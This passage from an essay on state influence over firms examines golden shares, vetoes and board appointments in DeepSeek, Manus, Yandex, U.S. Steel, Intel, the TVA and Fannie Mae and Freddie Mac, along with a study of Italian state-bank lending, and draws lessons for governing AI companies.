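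It is less certain whether the national fund kept its special position. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that outside investors other than the fund mostly have no votes, which suggests that the fund kept it. There is also a hint of this in the company registry. DeepSeek's registered capital grew by about 21.1 per cent, so the new shares make up about 17.4 per cent of the company, slightly more than the partnership's 17.3 per cent. The gap is roughly what 1 billion yuan would have bought, so the fund may again have invested directly. If it did, its direct stake would still be well under 1 per cent.

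Some state investors stayed out because they would not join the partnership, 世界新聞網 reports. Those who did join had almost no room to negotiate and received limited information about the company. So even in China, a founder with plenty of other offers could refuse to give state bodies information and voting rights. This could change if DeepSeek goes public, because it would then have to publish much more about itself. It aims to list in Shanghai early next year, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*.

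DeepSeek refused to give the state votes, but it was still not independent of officials. In January 2025, long before any state fund had invested in the company, its chatbot would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and a company that broke the rules could lose its right to operate.

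DeepSeek may also need state money in future. In 2025, state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to the Chinese private-equity funds that one data provider tracked, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, according to Chen (2026) in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. Liang could turn down investors he disliked partly because he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the first round, which few founders could do.

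### How officials stopped the sale of Manus

Chinese officials had no known seat at Manus, which makes AI agents, when they stopped its sale to Meta. The Chinese startup behind Manus had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Meta announced the purchase, for about $2 billion, in December 2025 and completed it early in 2026.

China began investigating Meta's acquisition of Manus in January. In March the authorities barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* (Liu, 2026). On 27 April the state planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the companies to cancel the deal. According to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, the agency could claim authority over Manus, a Singapore company, because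 teams in Beijing and Wuhan had developed its product.

Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to undo, and that China's order to reverse it was meant more as a warning to other companies and as leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). But in August, Manus announced that it was leaving Meta "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). By October, after the split, it had raised more than $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

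Blocking a foreign takeover does not by itself mean that officials have captured a firm. Many democracies review such deals, and China had an ordinary interest in keeping a valuable technology. The travel bans are more worrying, because an official who can keep a founder in the country can ask him for things unrelated to the sale. The founder has a strong personal reason to agree, and his agreement would not appear in any board vote.

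Other companies may face similar approval powers. IBTimes UK relays a report that American investors now need the government's permission to invest in ByteDance and the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun. A Chinese founder seeking foreign capital would then have to please officials even if no state body owned a share of the company.

### How much of this applies to a democracy

The Chinese cases seem to support Milhaupt and Zheng's view that who owns a company is a poor guide to how much the state controls it. ByteDance changed its content under pressure when it had no state director, DeepSeek's chatbot followed the official line when the company had no state investor, and Manus gave up a completed sale. But officials used powers that democratic governments have only in weaker forms. An American president generally cannot keep an AI founder in the country without legal grounds that a court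 can review, and a law that made chatbots support his party's values would probably fail under the First Amendment.

A board seat could add more to officials' power in the United States than in China. A Chinese regulator who already has other ways to change a company's content gains relatively little from a director. An American official, who has fewer lawful ways to threaten a company, might gain a good deal from a veto written into its charter, especially if the company had agreed to it. Evidence that seats change little in China therefore gives democracies little reassurance.

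China's experience also provides no evidence about what happens when a governing party loses an election and its opponents take over the state's rights in a company. The same party has ruled since 1949, so it is hard to distinguish the incumbents from the state that would outlast them. In a democracy, someone might leak a state director's improper request, and the next government would have a reason to investigate it.

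However, other governments could become shareholders in companies the way the Chinese state did in ByteDance. If TikTok's account is right, ByteDance gave up a board seat because it needed a licence. The American government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel in much the same way. Courts offer limited protection against such bargains, because a company that has just won the approval it wanted has little reason to sue.

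## How Yandex's public interest foundation worked and what became of it

Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine and ride-hailing service, also gave up special rights to get out of trouble with officials. It gave them to a foundation whose largest group of members came from universities, rather than to a ministry or a state fund. The foundation's formal design closely resembles the proposal to have independent people hold the public's rights in AI firms.

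### From Sberbank's golden share to the settlement of 2019

Yandex's Russian business belonged to a Dutch parent company, Yandex N.V., which later listed its shares on Nasdaq. In 2009 Sberbank, a state-owned savings bank, received a golden share that let it stop any single investor from acquiring a 25 per cent stake. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, told staff ten years later that the share was meant to keep out any big foreign or Russian buyer, ITMO News reported. But the political analyst Stanovaya (2019) writes in *Yandex Is Safe for Now, but Kremlin Compromise Is Fragile* that Yandex had little choice, because it needed protection from a businessman who wanted a merger and was acting under Vladimir Putin's supervision.

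The share gave Sberbank no say over what Yandex published, but officials had other ways to influence its content. In 2014 Putin hinted that Americans were covertly influencing the company, and politicians close to the security services accused it of helping the opposition. Stanovaya says Yandex responded by excluding content critical of the government from some of its services. She also says that in 2016 the central bank pushed Yandex to close online accounts that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny used to raise money, though the central bank denied interfering with his fundraising.

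In July 2019 Anton Gorelkin, a member of the Duma, Russia's lower house, introduced a bill to cap foreign ownership of "significant information resources" at 20 per cent. Yandex, with a Dutch parent and many foreign shareholders, could hardly have met that limit. Stanovaya calls the bill an ultimatum. In the talks that followed, Alexei Kudrin, then head of the state audit office, and Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, argued for keeping Yandex private, while the security services wanted tighter control. Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's domestic policy chief, mediated, and Putin personally approved the result.

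Yandex announced the settlement on 18 November 2019. The company would set up a Public Interest Foundation in Kaliningrad, which would take over Sberbank's golden share and get stronger rights. Gorelkin withdrew his bill within hours, although Meduza's *‘So we aren’t shaken’* reports that he said he was only revising it. Yandex's share price rose by nearly 5 per cent. About a week later Putin signed the change to Russian law that the foundation needed, and on 20 December Yandex's shareholders approved the plan.

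### What the foundation could do

The foundation could nominate two of the twelve directors of Yandex N.V., and anyone who wanted to own 10 per cent or more of the company needed the foundation's approval. According to The Moscow Times (2019), it could also veto agreements with foreign governments and deals that involved intellectual property or the transfer of Russian users' data.

Such decisions went first to a committee of Yandex's chief executive and the foundation's two nominees. Suppose Yandex wanted to sell its speech-recognition software to a German company, on terms that would limit its own use of the software in Russia. Under Yandex's *Public Interest Committee Charter* (2019), the committee could act only unanimously, so either nominee could hold up the sale. If the committee did not act within ten business days, Yandex's board could go ahead, but only with the foundation's approval.

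The Public Interest Foundation's *Charter*, as Yandex filed it in November 2019, required votes from at least five university nominees and one other member to approve the sale. There were normally only five university nominees, so any one of them could stop the sale by voting no or staying away.

Removing the head of Yandex's main Russian company was much harder. The foundation first had to declare a "special situation" concerning national security and give the company at least seven days to fix it. If the company failed, the members had to meet in person, with a notary certifying the decision. Removal required the votes of all five university nominees and two other members. The foundation could then have an interim head take over. According to press reports that Meduza cites, the previous head had to be reinstated once the company fixed the problem.

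A slower version of this procedure protected the foundation's other rights. If Yandex's shareholders rejected one of the foundation's nominees for director, or the board abolished the committee of three, the foundation could eventually have the head of the Russian company replaced.

All this would have been a serious obstacle to a founder who wanted to move technology abroad. A similar body at an AI firm could take only a few weeks to remove a founder who was building a secret model, which is more than most of the American proposals would allow. But it would have to find out about the model first. Yandex's committee could open investigations and question employees, but it needed the consent of the chief executive, who was a member, so he could probably have blocked an investigation of himself.

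These rules did not let the foundation order Yandex to bury a news story or give a critic's emails to the police. Its vetoes protected Russian data and technology from foreigners, so an official who wanted that kind of favour would have had to threaten a veto to get it.

### Who chose the members

The foundation had a board of eleven. Its charter divided the seats as follows.

| Seats | Who nominated them | How a member could be replaced |
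|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yandex's chief executive, who normally took one seat himself | The chief executive could replace the other two |
| 5 | Moscow State University, St Petersburg State University, the Higher School of Economics, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, and ITMO University | The university named someone else, with immediate effect |
| 3 | A business association, the Skolkovo business school, and a fund that supports a Moscow school | The institution proposed someone else, and at least two Yandex members and two university nominees had to agree |

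If Russian shareholders no longer held a majority of the votes in Yandex N.V., Yandex would lose one of its three seats and the Higher School of Economics would gain a second.

Some of the rules did protect the foundation's independence. Members had no fixed terms, so they didn't have to worry about renewal. The eight outside members were not supposed to work for state corporations or state-controlled companies, or to have held public office or a senior party post in the previous two full calendar years. They had to fill in an annual questionnaire about this. Yandex could challenge a member who seemed to break the rules and, if the member objected, could have an auditing firm decide.

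The state also had no direct way to pay the members. Only the Yandex group could fund the foundation, and the three Yandex members controlled its budget and any fees. To change the charter, officials would have needed the agreement of all eleven members and the prior approval of Yandex N.V.

But the unlimited terms did not protect the university nominees, because a university could replace its nominee at any time without giving a reason. All five universities were federal state institutions, and the president appoints the rectors of two of them, Moscow State and St Petersburg State. If one of their nominees voted against the Kremlin's wishes, the Kremlin could pressure the rector, who could send someone else to the next meeting.

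According to Meduza, the newspaper Vedomosti reported that Russia's presidential administration would choose the academic candidates for the foundation itself. Yandex was apparently content with this, because it much preferred scholars to people from state corporations, who might have had business interests of their own.

The appointments that followed are consistent with that report. According to The Bell's *Putin election campaign chief given role in Yandex management*, Yelena Shmeleva became head of the foundation. She had co-chaired Putin's 2018 election campaign and ran a centre for gifted students that he had thought up. Another member was Alexander Dyukov, whom The Bell describes as chairman of the board of the state-owned oil company Gazprom Neft.

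The independence rules did not mention work on a president's campaign, so Shmeleva may well have met them. It is less clear how Dyukov did, though perhaps a chairman did not count as an employee. The members could also accept a candidate who did not meet the rules, but only for the three seats that did not belong to Yandex or the universities.

The two directors the foundation was to nominate to Yandex's own board had similar connections. Alexei Komissarov was a close ally of Kiriyenko, according to Stanovaya, and Alexei Yakovitsky ran VTB Capital, the investment arm of a state bank. Stanovaya concluded that "the keys to Yandex's security" had passed from Gref to the presidential administration.

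Yandex's lawyers had written detailed rules about whom members worked for and what they owned, but the state's influence came through the institutions that nominated them. However carefully a firm screens members, they will not be independent if the government can tell the nominating institutions whom to send. An AI firm that copied the design would need nominating institutions whose leaders could refuse a president without losing their jobs.

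The charter gave five seats to university nominees, three to the company and three to other institutions. With all five university nominees on its side, the Kremlin would have needed only one other member to use most of the foundation's powers, and two to remove the head of the Russian company. If Vedomosti was right, officials already had most of the votes they needed when the foundation opened.

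### War and the sale of the Russian business

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex's shares on the 28th. Western governments did not sanction Yandex itself, but in June the European Union sanctioned Volozh, who then stepped down as chief executive. He also gave up his say over how a trustee would cast his family's large block of votes. The European Union's sanctions therefore ended the founder's control of Yandex, and the foundation played no part.

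That September, Yandex completed the sale of its news service and Zen, a blogging platform, to VK, a state-controlled social media company run by Kiriyenko's son. Yandex received a food delivery business in return and presented the deal as a strategic exit from media. For a government that wanted to control what Russians read, the sale was probably a bigger gain than anything in the foundation's charter. There is no public sign that the foundation forced the sale.

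In December 2022 Kudrin, who had just left the audit office and knew the Kremlin well, joined Yandex as an adviser. The company was by then planning to break itself up, and a board committee had been studying the options since July. Yakovitsky, a director chosen in the 2019 settlement, sat on that committee and so helped to decide what would happen to the company.

Yandex's *Shareholder Circular* (2024) lists alternatives that the committee rejected, such as moving the parent company to Russia, handing control to local managers, or keeping part of the business. Instead, Yandex N.V. agreed in February 2024 to sell all its Russian businesses for 475 billion roubles, or about $5.2 billion. Those businesses brought in more than 95 per cent of its revenue.

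The price was low because the Russian government required a discount of at least 50 per cent from an appraised value. It imposed this condition on sellers from "unfriendly" countries generally, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Russian Countermeasures* explains. For comparison, the whole group, including the businesses it was keeping, had recently been worth about $10.2 billion on the stock market.

Yandex's Russian managers took 35 per cent of the buying fund, the oil company Lukoil took 15 per cent through a fund it owned, and three businessmen shared the rest. No state body was among the buyers.

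The sale needed the foundation's approval, which the foundation intended to give, according to the circular. It also needed unanimous approval from a government commission. The presidential administration, the economy and finance ministries, and the central bank each had a representative on the commission, so any one of them could have stopped the deal. Putin also had to consent, because the group owned a bank. By 2024 the Kremlin had so many ways to block the sale that the foundation's veto added almost nothing.

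Shareholders approved the sale in March 2024, and the first stage, covering about 68 per cent of the Russian business, closed soon afterwards.

### Whether the foundation made the difference

The foundation probably did not cause Yandex's foreign owners to lose the company at half price. But they lost it less than five years after Yandex accepted the foundation, which was full of Kremlin allies, so someone who distrusts state checks could blame the foundation.

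The foundation used some of its powers. It had nominees on Yandex's board, and the 2024 sale required its approval. But no veto by the foundation or attempt to declare a special situation has become public. This may be because managers dropped any plan they expected it to refuse, which would be anticipatory compliance.

The terms of the sale could reflect this. The businesses that stayed with the Dutch parent, including Nebius, an AI cloud company, got only temporary licences to the technology that Yandex's Russian businesses had created. The foundation could have demanded this restriction, but so could the buyers, who also got a promise that the Dutch company would not compete with them for five years.

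The break-up had many other causes. The Moscow Times (2024) attributes it to Western sanctions, while the circular gives as much weight to Russian measures. A decree of April 2023 allowed the state to take over the Russian assets of foreign companies, and a law passed that August made it possible to end foreign control of important Russian businesses. Under that law, Yandex could face much of what Gorelkin's bill had threatened in 2019, with or without the foundation's consent.

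The fate of other foreign companies is better evidence. In 2023 the Russian state took over the local businesses of Danone, the French food company, and Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, although officials had no golden share or nominated directors in either business. Carlsberg had already signed an agreement with a buyer, and Danone had reportedly narrowed its list of buyers to three. Officials surely cared more about Yandex than about a dairy or a brewer, which makes it even harder to believe that they would have left Yandex under Dutch control if the foundation had never existed.

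Yandex arguably did better than those two. It chose its buyers and expected to receive the cash outside Russia, in Chinese yuan, whereas sellers usually had to leave the money in Russia or wait for it. The foundation may have helped by reassuring officials that they already had some hold over the company. But Kudrin's contacts could explain the better outcome just as well, as could the fear that Yandex's engineers would emigrate after a seizure.

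The case therefore gives some support to the view that seats and vetoes change little. Yandex was already excluding critical content before the foundation existed, and the state could have broken up the company without it. But officials spent months in 2019 bargaining for the foundation, which suggests that it gave them something. They had no decree then that let them take over a foreign-owned company, so the foundation's vetoes were probably most valuable to them at that time and lost most of their value once the war gave the president broader powers.

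### What Yandex got for its concession

In November 2019, Stanovaya wrote that Yandex had "gained time" but that the settlement was unlikely to survive a new attack. She reports that Yandex's negotiators were euphoric, though they admitted that the victory was fragile.

Yandex's shares kept trading in New York for another 27 months, until Russia invaded Ukraine. Nobody knows whether the Duma would have passed Gorelkin's bill, so it is hard to say how much of that time Yandex owed to the settlement. If the Kremlin was bluffing, Yandex gave away its vetoes unnecessarily. But the bill could have destroyed the company's ownership structure, so even a small chance that it would pass made the concession look worthwhile.

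The concession has also outlasted the danger officials used to justify it. They said they were worried about foreign control of Yandex, and the 2024 sale separated the Russian business from its Dutch parent. Yandex N.V. told its shareholders that the foundation's golden share in the Dutch company was now obsolete and that it would cancel the share. But the foundation was to receive another golden share, in the new Russian holding company, according to Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex*. A fund for Yandex's managers was to hold a second special share, letting them veto certain board and shareholder decisions. That gives the managers their own protection, though it would not help them against a decree.

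## Veto shares and political appointments in the United States and Europe

After the invasion of Ukraine, the Kremlin could take over a company by decree and hardly needed the foundation's vetoes. American and European officials more often have to rely on rights in a charter, contract or statute, and people can sue them or vote them out if they misuse those rights. Such vetoes are new in the United States, so it is hard to say how well these limits keep American officials to a veto's stated purpose. The main test so far is the golden share the Trump administration took in U.S. Steel in June 2025.

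### What the U.S. Steel share covers

President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump's order of 13 June 2025, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, kept the ban unless the companies signed a national security agreement with the government. That agreement is not public, as Weil notes, but U.S. Steel filed its new charter with the securities regulator. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the charter clause that lists the decisions needing written consent.

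| Decision | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois | Until 18 June 2027, except for temporary idling or events beyond the company's control |
| Close, idle or sell any other plant | The same, until 18 June 2035 |
| Reduce or delay promised investment | Depends on the company getting permits quickly |
| Cut employees' base salaries | Until 18 June 2030 |
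| Charge less than 85% of a published steel price index | Measured on average spot prices over six months |
| Buy a competing American business | Only if the purchase is material |
| Change where it gets steel and raw materials in the US | Only material changes, and not those meant to benefit the company or its customers |
| Take direct financial help from Japan's government | Commercial loans from state lenders and aid for research in Japan are allowed |
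| Ignore the government's recommendations on trade actions | No end date |
| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home abroad | No end date |
| Amend the charter | Except as the security agreement allows |

If the company does any of these things without consent, the act is void. The government cannot transfer the share and gets no dividends or other votes from it, according to Holland & Knight (2025), but it can appoint one director.

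While "Donald J. Trump is serving as President", the consent must come from him or someone he designates. At any other time it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the share goes "to whoever the president is", but under the charter's wording Trump would lose the right when he leaves office, and his successor would not inherit it directly. Stephen Heifetz, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments, told S&P Global (2025) that one could argue the difference doesn't really matter, because the agencies report to the president anyway.

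The deal also gave U.S. Steel's managers some protection. Ancora, an investment firm, had tried to replace the chief executive, David Burritt, a few months earlier. The company's charter bars anyone connected with Ancora from serving as Trump's designee and using the veto on his behalf.

In November 2025, Trump filled both posts. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) named William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department under secretary, as his designee and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the department, to the board. The companies had announced an "independent" director, but Shapiro keeps the seat only while he works for the government, and Trump can remove him sooner. The letter cites the sixth version of the charter, but the list above comes from the fifth, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government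 ‘Golden Share’*, so some terms may have changed.

### The phone call about Granite City

In early September 2025, less than three months after the deal closed, U.S. Steel told workers at Granite City that operations would stop in November, though it would keep paying the nearly 800 employees. Political Wire's *Trump Invokes ‘Golden Share’ to Block U.S. Steel* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, phoned Burritt after hearing of the plan and told him that the administration would not allow it and that Trump would invoke the share. On 19 September the company reversed its decision and said it would supply the plant with steel slabs "indefinitely", according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025).

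Transport Topics reported that the White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". Burritt later denied that Trump had vetoed anything. In CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, he said the company had restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because customers wanted more steel. The White House and Burritt could both be right, since a successful threat would have made a veto unnecessary. The company might also have argued that its plan was only a "temporary idling", which needs no consent, but it gave in before anyone had to decide whether the plan qualified.

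In June 2026, CBS News asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the government had exercised its golden share in U.S. Steel, and he said "a little bit" (*Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). If the company were thinking about cuts, he said, officials would be "just chatting with them" about ways to grow instead. Burritt, U.S. Steel's chief executive, told Semafor that the share had not changed the company's strategy (*US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off*, 2026), but he has good reason to say so because he needs the government's consent to close a plant.

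In his letter, Trump gives the share's purpose as national security, which he says "depends on the continued operation" of U.S. Steel and its plants. If that is right, officials used the share properly to keep Granite City open, but they could also properly use it to block any closure anywhere in the company. The trade expert Scott Lincicome, whom Techdirt quotes, disputes the premise, saying that the American military needs very little domestic steel and gets none of it from U.S. Steel.

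Lutnick, however, said the government was there only because it cared about American steelworkers and the growth of American steel. The politician in Shleifer and Vishny's model wants jobs from a firm, and here Nippon pays for them while the Treasury pays nothing. But this is ordinary politics, some distance from capture by officials. The threat became public within days, and Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat in Congress, celebrated the result.

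Contract talks with the United Steelworkers in 2026 gave Trump another opportunity to use the share. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), thought the share could help the union, because the company had already promised the government some of the job protection that unions normally bargain for. But the share does not stop the company from moving jobs to non-union plants in America, and Velazquez called it "a wild card" under a president who does not define himself by his support for unions. The union and the company later reached a tentative deal that included $4.5 billion of investment at union sites. WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026) mentions no intervention by Trump.

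### Intel's largest shareholder

The US government took a financial stake in Intel instead of veto rights. In August 2025 it agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for 433 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), Intel was already due to receive all of this money under two federal programmes. The Commerce Department made the shares a condition of payment.

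The department must vote for the Intel board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board does not recommend. It can vote as it likes if a proposal would break the agreement, make the agreement hard to keep, or "materially and adversely impact" Intel's relationship with the government. Officials could interpret the last exception very broadly. A shareholder proposal to stop selling Intel's chips to the military would clearly qualify, and one to replace a chief executive whom the president liked might too.

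Otherwise the stake makes Intel's managers harder to remove. Intel warned investors that the government's votes would reduce other shareholders' influence over who sits on the board. If a government took 10 per cent of an AI firm on these terms, it would have to vote for the founder's preferred directors even if other shareholders were trying to remove him. That would make capture by insiders slightly easier.

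The deal also gives Intel a strong reason not to sell its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's stake in the business falls below 51 per cent within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. Intel sold new shares at $95 in August 2026, according to Intel (2026). At that price, if Intel lost control of the foundry, the government could buy the shares for about $18 billion less than they were worth, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel's directors would weigh that loss in deciding whether to sell, even if no official contacted them.

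There is less evidence that officials have influenced Intel through the stake in other ways. Intel warned that the stake, together with the government's powers over laws and regulations, might limit its ability to make deals. But companies list such risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Intel described no actual request. The government also gave up some of its hold on Intel by releasing the company from most of its duties under the earlier grant agreement. Straight Arrow News reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the administration for failing to secure worker protections in the deal. Trump's demand that Lip-Bu Tan resign as chief executive came before the government owned any shares, so it is not evidence of what the stake let officials do.

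### The European test for golden shares

European governments have held golden shares for longer, and the European Court of Justice has ruled on which of them are lawful. The court starts from the principle that investors should be able to move capital freely between member states. A veto that might deter investors restricts that freedom, even if it treats foreign and domestic buyers alike.

A government needs a legitimate public interest to keep such a veto. If it relies on public security, there must be a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". The veto must help to protect that interest and go no further than necessary. Officials must apply objective criteria that companies can know in advance, and companies must be able to challenge a decision in court.

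In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares in a pipeline company and in Distrigaz, a gas company. Each company had to notify the energy minister before selling, pledging or changing the use of its strategic assets, and he had 21 days to object. He could also appoint two non-voting representatives to each board. They had four working days to ask him to annul a decision that went against national energy policy. If he did not act within another eight working days, the decision became final.

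The court approved of several features of this arrangement. The companies did not have to wait for permission, and a minister who wanted to intervene had to act quickly. He could intervene only in certain decisions, and only if the aims of energy policy were at risk. He also had to give formal reasons, which a court could review. The judges accepted Belgium's word on this last point because the European Commission, which had brought the case, had not contradicted it.

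On the same day, the European Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Anyone who wanted more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of Elf needed the economy minister's approval in advance. The minister could also oppose the sale of controlling stakes in four subsidiaries. France wanted to protect its oil supplies, and the court accepted that aim, as it had accepted Belgium's. But French law limited the minister only by a general reference to the national interest, so investors could not tell when he would refuse approval.

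The French and Belgian rules differed less in wording than their opposite results suggest. Belgium's minister could object to a sale if he considered that it harmed "the national interest in the energy sector", which is not very precise either. The deadlines, the duty to give reasons and the court review probably did more than the wording to save the Belgian shares. Nigel Lawson's vague promise about the Britoil share included none of these safeguards and looks much more like the French case.

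The test also has a gap, because the court wrote it to protect investors and did not ask whether ministers had used the vetoes to help themselves politically. Belgium had told the Commission in 1998 that it had never used its rights, but the companies may still have changed their plans to avoid a veto.

### U.S. Steel by the European standard

European law does not bind the American government, but the test is useful for judging the U.S. Steel share. The American charter does well on one point, because it lists the decisions that need consent, often with dates and figures. U.S. Steel therefore knows exactly how far it can cut its prices before it needs permission.

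It does much worse on the grounds for refusal, because the consent clause gives none. Trump could refuse consent to a plant closure because it would threaten the supply of steel for warships or because the plant was in a state he needed to win. The clause also sets no deadline, does not require reasons and provides no appeal. The unpublished security agreement may add some of these safeguards, but the company's competitors and workers cannot know whether it does. In a letter from Rep. Mrvan's office, members of Congress complained that it was unclear how the decisions would be made and whom officials would consult.

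Some of the vetoes also seem to go further than national security requires. A government might want to keep steel plants open in case of war, but it is less clear why it needs a veto over lower steel prices. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that the terms were "not that different" from usual practice, since security agreements with foreign buyers often require American locations or a government-approved director. But he knew of no other case in which the government had taken shares or required capital spending.

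The share would therefore probably fail the European test. But stricter terms might not have changed what happened at Granite City, because a court cannot review a phone call as easily as a minister's decision. A deadline would have helped more, because under the Belgian rules a company that ignored an informal threat would know within weeks whether the minister would carry it out. An AI firm whose next model was waiting for approval would value that certainty even more, and an official with 21 days to decide would have less time to ask for favours.

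### The Tennessee Valley Authority loses its quorum

Governments can also influence an organisation by changing its board. The US president appoints the directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that supplies power to about 10 million people. The TVA began 2025 with six directors and three vacancies, according to the Sierra Club's *Trump’s Intervention Leaves TVA Paralyzed Without Board Members* (2025). The board needed five directors to take major decisions.

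Trump dismissed Michelle Moore from the TVA board on 27 March without giving a public reason (Inside Climate News, *Trump Fires Clean Energy Leader From TVA Board*). Days later he dismissed the chairman, Joe Ritch, which left four directors and no quorum. Ritch's dismissal came one day after the board had appointed a new chief executive and weeks before it was to vote on its long-term energy strategy (Camacho, 2025, *Trump fires TVA chair, leaves utility without a quorum*). Trump later removed a third director, Beth Geer.

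By October 2025, the vacancies at the TVA had lasted more than six months. At a hearing on new nominees that month, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025) heard that the vacancies still prevented the TVA from planning new power stations, approving its 2025 energy plan or connecting some large new customers.

Trump's motive can only be inferred. The Sierra Club, which campaigns for clean energy, called Moore a champion of renewable power, and she had voted against a budget that moved decisions on fossil fuel projects away from the board. But Tennessee's two senators had just called the TVA's leaders unfit to lead a nuclear revival. Camacho (2025), in *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions*, adds that the dismissals made it harder to get a nuclear project to regulators. That is an odd result if Trump was acting on the senators' complaint. He may simply have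 wanted his own people on the board.

He had been more open about his reasons in 2020. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump fires the Tennessee Valley Authority chair* (2020), he dismissed the TVA's chairman and another director, criticised the utility for hiring foreign workers, and threatened to remove more directors if it continued. In March 2026 he instructed the board to cap every employee's total pay, including the chief executive's, at $500,000 a year if its annual pay survey supported that (the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). Directors who remembered the earlier dismissals would have found it hard to treat this as a suggestion.

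A president who can dismiss directors can stop a board from working even before he finds replacements. If an AI firm needed a public committee's approval for each new model, dismissing the members would keep new models off the market. If the committee could only object, their dismissal would leave nobody to object to a founder's plans.

### A regulator in the chair at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee a large part of America's mortgages. They have private shareholders, but the Federal Housing Finance Agency has run them as conservator since the 2008 financial crisis, so it could already overrule their boards. In March 2025 the agency's new director, Bill Pulte, replaced most of their board members and became chairman of both companies. The agency removed eight members from Fannie Mae's board and six from Freddie Mac's, according to American Banker.

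National Mortgage News' *New FHFA chief revamps Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac's boards* describes some of the people Pulte chose, including his agency's general counsel, a former executive of his own investment firm, and an engineer who had worked for Elon Musk and on Musk's government cost-cutting project. Within days Pulte also dismissed Freddie Mac's chief executive, Diana Reid, people close to the company told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to ask him what authority he had to chair companies he regulated.

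It is hard to tell which later policies came from the new boards. In June 2025, for example, Pulte ordered both companies to prepare to count borrowers' cryptocurrency as an asset when they assess mortgages. He gave that order as regulator, so he could have given it to the old boards too. He may have wanted new directors because the old ones might have objected or resigned in public, but this is only a guess.

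Pulte's order required the companies' boards to approve their cryptocurrency proposals before sending them to the agency for review. Because he held both jobs, he would chair the meetings that approved the plans and then judge them himself. If the official who decides whether an AI model is safe to release also chaired the company that made it, nobody outside the firm would check his judgement or the founder's.

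## What studies find when politicians influence boards

Nobody knows what the old directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have done about cryptocurrency, so it is hard to tell how much difference the new ones made. Economists can better estimate the effect of political influence by comparing many firms. Several of the best studies are about banks, because banks keep detailed records of their loans and politicians have often influenced who runs them.

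The main difficulty is selection. Suppose a company that depends on defence contracts hires a retired minister as a director and keeps an unprofitable factory open in a marginal constituency. It may have kept the factory open because he asked, or it may have done both things to please the government and would have kept the factory open without him. *Politics and Finance* (Akey, Gupta and Lewellen, 2025), a review of the research, notes that companies form political ties through their boards. Comparing firms with and without such ties therefore mixes up the two explanations. A convincing study needs something that changes what politicians want from a firm, or what they can get from it, while the firm itself stays the same.

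### Cheaper loans where the chairman's party was strong

In the early 1990s, state-owned banks held more than half of Italy's banking assets. The political parties chose these banks' chairmen and chief executives through a committee, where each party's weight depended on its strength in Parliament. In 1992 the committee met three times and made 131 appointments.

*The effects of government ownership on bank lending* (Sapienza, 2004) compares the interest rates that 85 banks charged nearly 7,000 companies between 1991 and 1995. Most of these companies borrowed from both a state bank and a private bank in the same year, so Sapienza could compare the rates the same company was charged. After adjusting for differences between the banks, such as their size and bad loans, she found that state banks charged 0.44 percentage points less than private banks, which would save a company €4,400 a year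 on a €1 million loan.

Cheap loans from a state bank don't prove political influence. The bank might be helping companies that private banks neglect, or its managers might judge risk badly. Neglect is unlikely here, because the companies used, on average, less than 14 per cent of the credit their private banks offered them, and the largest companies got the biggest discounts.

Sapienza then tested for political influence more directly. She used newspapers to identify the chairman's party at 36 state banks, and compared the banks' interest rates with that party's share of the vote in each borrower's province. Banks charged lower rates where their chairman's party was stronger. A national bank with a Christian Democrat chairman charged about 0.125 percentage points less in Avellino, where the party won about 52 per cent of the vote, than in Bolzano, where it won about 7 per cent.

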